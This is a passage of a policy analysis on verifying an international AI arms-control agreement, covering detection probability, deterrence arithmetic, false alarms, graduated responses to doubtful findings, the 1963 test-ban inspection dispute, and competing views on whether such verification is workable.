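Some harmful uses, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, may take only a few chips and one user. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost between $1,000 and $8,000 in three years.

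Baker and colleagues leave small uses out so that states can set rules for the most advanced models and their mass deployment without intruding on everyone else. That is a sensible limit on surveillance, but if the compute needed keeps falling, this kind of oversight can't hold a capability back forever. What it can provide is time:

Warning time = log(compute used for the first model ÷ compute available to a small group) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

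If a dangerous ability first appears in a declared model trained with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a small group with 15 H100s for a year would need a training method about 185 times as efficient to reproduce it. Other governments would have a little over two years to prepare if training efficiency improves 10× a year, and almost five if it improves 3× a year. Governments might have only months if the group could copy or distil the model.

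Governments could use the time to repair vulnerable software, screen orders for dangerous genetic material and improve their defences against epidemics. This work would be expensive, and the protection would never be complete because an attacker needs only one weakness the defenders missed. But it would help against small clusters, copied models and countries outside the agreement, and it would require no inspectors. Governments would have to know when to start, so the most useful entry in a declaration may be an early report that a model has shown a dangerous ability.

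## How much certainty is enough, and what follows a doubtful finding

No arms control agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable, as Harack and colleagues point out, and an AI agreement wouldn't be either. Governments would have to decide how much doubt they can live with and what to do when a check gives an unclear result. Four terms describe what they have to weigh:

- Detection probability is the chance that inspectors discover a violation. The number means little without a size and a deadline, such as a 90 percent chance of discovering a secret run of 10^25 FLOP within a year.
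- Timeliness is how soon inspectors discover the violation, compared with how long the violator needs to finish it.
- A false alarm is a finding that makes honest conduct look like a violation.
- Deterrence means that a state able to cheat decides not to, because it expects to lose more than it would gain.

Detection doesn't have to be nearly certain to deter. Suppose cheating is worth *G* to a state that gets away with it, and costs the state *L*, in sanctions or a renewed arms race, if others catch it in time. Cheating is a bad bet if:

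Detection probability > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If the loss is nine times the gain, a detection probability just above 10 percent is enough. If the loss and the gain are equal, the probability has to exceed 50 percent. If other states do nothing, the loss is zero and no detection probability is high enough.

Late detection deters less because a state that has already trained its model keeps the gain. The detection probability then has to exceed *G* ÷ *L*. If the loss is twice the gain, the required probability rises from 33 to 50 percent. Governments can't put exact numbers on *G* and *L*, but the formula shows why a mediocre check backed by a firm response can deter more than an excellent check that leads to no response.

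Verifiers can usually get results faster by paying more. According to Baker and colleagues, making most checks several times faster raises their cost by about the same factor, because inspectors have to repeat them more often. Saving a few hours is worth little if governments then take days to discuss the result.

### The weakest link

A state can hide a violation by getting past just one of the four checks that Baker and colleagues describe, and it will probably choose the one most likely to fail.

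Suppose four checks would catch violations with probabilities of 95, 90, 80 and 30 percent, the last being the search for hidden clusters. A careful cheater would use a hidden cluster and be caught about 30 percent of the time. Raising the 95 percent to 99 would not change that, but raising the 30 percent to 60 would double the chance of catching the cheater. This rule is approximate, because a state might accept a higher risk of detection at a declared site if a secret data center would cost too much.

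Baker and colleagues also note an exception for small violations that add up. Suppose an agreement forbids secret work on more than 1,000 H100s. A state could hide the work of 600 chips within the margin of error at declared clusters and run another 600 at an undeclared site, exceeding the limit only when the two are combined. They suggest adding a buffer by having each check look for violations half as large as the agreement forbids. The buffer would have to be larger if a state could spread the work over all four checks, and smaller violations are harder to find.

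Splitting a violation into parts can raise or lower the cheater's risk of being caught. If a check has a 30 percent chance of catching the whole violation and a 10 percent chance of catching half of it, splitting the violation evenly between two independent checks of this kind lowers the overall risk to 19 percent. If the chance of catching each half is 20 percent, splitting raises the risk to 36 percent.

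### When several layers help

A verifier can strengthen a weak check by adding another that covers the same question, so that a cheater has to evade both. Harack and colleagues give the example of one check that a cheater can evade 20 percent of the time and another that a cheater can evade 5 percent of the time. If the two are independent, a cheater can evade both only 1 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.05).

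A shared weakness can undo most of the benefit of using two checks. Suppose that in 4 percent of cases the state can defeat both checks with a single trick, while each check's overall failure rate stays the same. Both checks then fail together in about 4.2 percent of cases, which is barely better than the stronger check alone.

Some of the proposed layers share weaknesses. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to record what a cluster computed, one using security features in the chips and the other using devices on the network. A flaw in the chips wouldn't affect the network devices, but both methods send their records to the same jointly secured data center for analysis, so anyone who corrupted that data center could defeat both. Both methods also rely on inspectors to notice tampering. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would both fail if staff were too frightened to speak.

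Other combinations are stronger than multiplication suggests, because evading one layer makes a cheater easier to catch through another. A state that wants to break the security of AI chips needs experts. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could offer most of the leading ones a chance to report privately. A data center under the sea would be invisible to satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees could reveal it. A technical check is therefore probably best paired with one that relies on people, rather than with a second device of the same kind.

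### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could be AI data centers, and five of them are secret AI data centers. A test flags 95 percent of the secret sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On average it will flag 4.75 secret sites and 49.75 innocent ones, so only about 9 percent of its roughly 55 alarms will be real.

The test is good by most standards, but innocent buildings outnumber secret ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. A completely honest country with 1,000 such buildings would produce 50 alarms, and nobody could distinguish it from the cheater by the number of alarms.

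A second test with the same error rates can help, depending on how the verifier combines the results. The table assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently.

| Inspectors respond when | Alarms | Share that are real | Chance of flagging a given secret site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only test flags a site | 55 | 9 percent | 95 percent |
| Either of two tests flags it | 102 | 5 percent | 99.8 percent |
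| Both tests flag it | 7 | 64 percent | 90 percent |

If one alarm is enough to flag a site, each added layer therefore also adds false alarms. Requiring two alarms cuts the workload from 55 sites to seven and lowers the detection rate by only five percentage points. At the 18 inspections a year that New START allowed, inspectors would need three years to visit 55 sites and less than five months to visit seven. But two tests based on the same satellite images would probably flag the same warehouses by mistake, so the workload would fall by much less.

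### What to do about an unclear result

With odds like these, a single alarm can't justify sanctions, though it does justify a question. Baker and colleagues suggest responses that become gradually more costly. Suppose a power sensor picks up the rhythm of training at a cluster whose operator has declared only inference:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation. Earlier arms control treaties had permanent commissions of experts for such questions.
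2. Inspectors examine that site more closely than they could examine every site. They check more chips, interview more staff and re-run more of the declared work. The IAEA does something similar when it measures a nuclear plant's whole inventory again.
3. The operator allows more access than usual. A test that normally reports only "pass" or "fail" might report some details, and as a last resort inspectors might read the code.
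4. The operator switches off some or all of its chips while the investigation continues.
5. Other governments impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty in only some of the doubtful cases.

Close inspections are expensive for the operator too, so it has a reason to keep good records. Wider access is riskier because even a few kilobytes of test results could reveal an algorithm.

A pause protects everyone while the facts are unclear, but only against violations at declared clusters. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume in another calculation, stopping 10,000 H100s for 30 days would waste about $14 million of computing, which a government could easily afford. The same pause would hurt far more if it covered all of a country's AI chips, so a rival might be tempted to demand one on weak evidence.

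Partial penalties are meant for a state that commits many violations, each too unclear to punish in full. They work badly when most alarms are false. If governments imposed 9 percent of the full penalty for each alarm in the example, the honest country with 50 alarms would suffer the equivalent of 4.5 full penalties. Governments would first have to resolve most alarms by easier means.

Verifiers also have to determine who broke the rules, since a cloud company may not know what a customer ran on its chips. Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and host governments to report violations they notice. A company that stayed silent about an obvious violation would then look like an accomplice.

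### Who decides, and how fast

In the nuclear system, inspectors and enforcers are separate. The IAEA checks compliance and refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto Council resolutions, so the Council could hardly punish either of them for breaking an AI agreement.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, proposes that the two countries jointly run a technical office to compare records and request access to suspicious sites. They would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what would follow, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. The agreement wouldn't force either government to act, but it would leave less to argue about in a crisis. A neutral body might win more trust than a joint office, though Baker and colleagues warn that it would take longer to set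 up and lack access to a major state's intelligence. They mention a compromise in which a national office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

The steps also take time. Suppose a sensor flags the 100-day run from the earlier example on day 20, the operator takes two weeks to explain it, and a close inspection takes a month. The inspectors would have an answer around day 64, early enough to stop the run. But the same 10,000 chips can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days. For a limit that low, the operator would have to stop the run first and explain it afterwards, or the chips would need built-in checks that block it.

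The inspected state may want some delay before inspectors see its records, because old secrets are less useful to a rival. Harack and colleagues suggest that the state hand over hashes of its records immediately and the records themselves later, with the delay shrinking as trust grows. But a false record could go unnoticed until the inspectors saw it.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over how much doubt to accept when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. Inspectors might also have seen things unrelated to testing.

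The Eisenhower administration wanted a yearly quota of inspections based on "scientific facts and detection capabilities" and rejected one based on "a purely political decision", according to a document in an online archive run by the human rights group ICAAD. Yet the number the United States asked for kept falling as it bargained with the Soviet Union. In a letter published by the American Presidency Project, President Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten. Khrushchev had accepted inspections in principle in December 1962, but no more than two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

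By March 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that better seismology had made even this demand look unwarranted. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. In April the press reported a Western offer of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

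Khrushchev withdrew his offer on 15 July. The American and British negotiators replied that they would accept a ban in three environments without any inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, but it still allowed underground testing, the one kind that needed inspectors.

Daley reads both three and seven as political judgments about how much doubt to accept. Better instruments left fewer events to inspect, but science couldn't settle how many inspections were enough, as the data center example shows. If five of 55 flagged sites are secret and inspectors choose among the 55 at random, three inspections have a 25 percent chance of reaching at least one secret site. Seven have a 51 percent chance, and 18 have an 87 percent chance. A government may reject even 87 percent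 if it fears one hidden cluster above all else, or accept 25 percent if it is more afraid of an unrestrained race.

Opponents of an agreement can also use real uncertainty to block it. During the test-ban debate, experts knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Critics assumed this would be easy, while supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Daley expects the same argument over AI, with opponents presenting every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless.

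Daley thinks better monitoring may even make agreement harder. Software that detects forbidden runs well can also reveal, from routine reports, how quickly a laboratory experiments or how often its chips fail. The inspected state then shares less data, which leaves more doubt, and critics in the other country demand more access. To slow this cycle, Daley proposes that both sides test in advance what each method detects and what it gives away. Scientists from several countries spent two decades on similar groundwork for a later nuclear test ban.

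### Is AI arms control workable?

For rules on data center computing, Harack and colleagues answer "no" today and "yes" after five years of serious effort. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that such agreements would fail and would harm the United States. Daley takes a position between the two.

| | Can states check each other? | What the answer depends on | What to do now |
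|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | In data centers, within about five years | Governments that want it enough to build the equipment | Develop and test the equipment, and track chips |
| Daley | Perhaps well enough to give advance warning of large training runs | Both sides preferring warning to surprise | Run joint technical tests |
| Dodge and Hochberg | Almost impossible with a hostile state | The nature of AI and of China's government | Deny China and its allies chips, tools and expertise |

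The optimistic case relies on equipment outside the AI chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install these devices in as little as several months of focused work. Older factories can make them, so both sides could watch the production. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) adds a commercial motive, which is that the same tools could be used to prove to customers which model they are using or that nobody is copying their data. But Harack shares the doubts that today's confidential computing would withstand an attack by a great power, and the five-year estimate is an expert judgment rather than a tested schedule.

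Dodge and Hochberg's main technical argument is that AI is a general-purpose tool rather than a weapon that inspectors can count. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change in the inventory. (They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.) The argument raises a serious problem for rules on how people use AI, but it is much weaker against declaring chips or the size of training runs, because those numbers don't depend on what the AI is used for.

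They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the treaty. Their precedents are the Soviet Union and Germany after the Treaty of Versailles. The Soviet record supports them better on biological weapons, which nobody inspected, than on missiles, where the treaties had extensive checks. They acknowledge that other countries knew about Germany's violations and did nothing, so better inspections wouldn't have helped. That is a good reason to settle the consequences in advance.

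Their third objection is that China is behind in AI models and chips, so a slowdown would help it catch up. This objection applies to limits, but much less to an agreement that only requires each side to report. Reports would still reduce the leader's advantage of surprise, and Daley accepts that a country confident of a large and lasting lead would have little reason to join. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long an AI lead lasts, which nobody knows.

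Dodge and Hochberg would rather use the lead while it exists, by cutting rivals off from chips, manufacturing tools, software and cloud services. This doesn't need China's consent and can be useful even if some chips get through. But it depends on tracking chips around the world, and they concede that current enforcement is far too lax. They also cite estimates that control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, that would leave the United States with 50 to 71 percent of its leverage after the five years that Harack and colleagues want for preparation. Washington could restrict chip sales and fund verification research at the same time, and would then have a choice when the restrictions stopped working.

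China's position on inspections and data exchange is much less clear. Dodge and Hochberg say Beijing strongly favours AI arms control because it plans to exploit it. They describe China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 as a set of proposals for cooperation, technology sharing and common frameworks, and mention no Chinese offer of inspections or data. China's response to American calls to pace AI development has not suggested much eagerness for limits either.

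China would have a practical reason to hesitate before declaring its chips. A complete list would include smuggled American chips, possibly hundreds of thousands, and their serial numbers could lead US investigators to the dealers who supplied them. China might therefore insist on an amnesty for chips it already holds, or on a neutral body that keeps the serial numbers from the US government.
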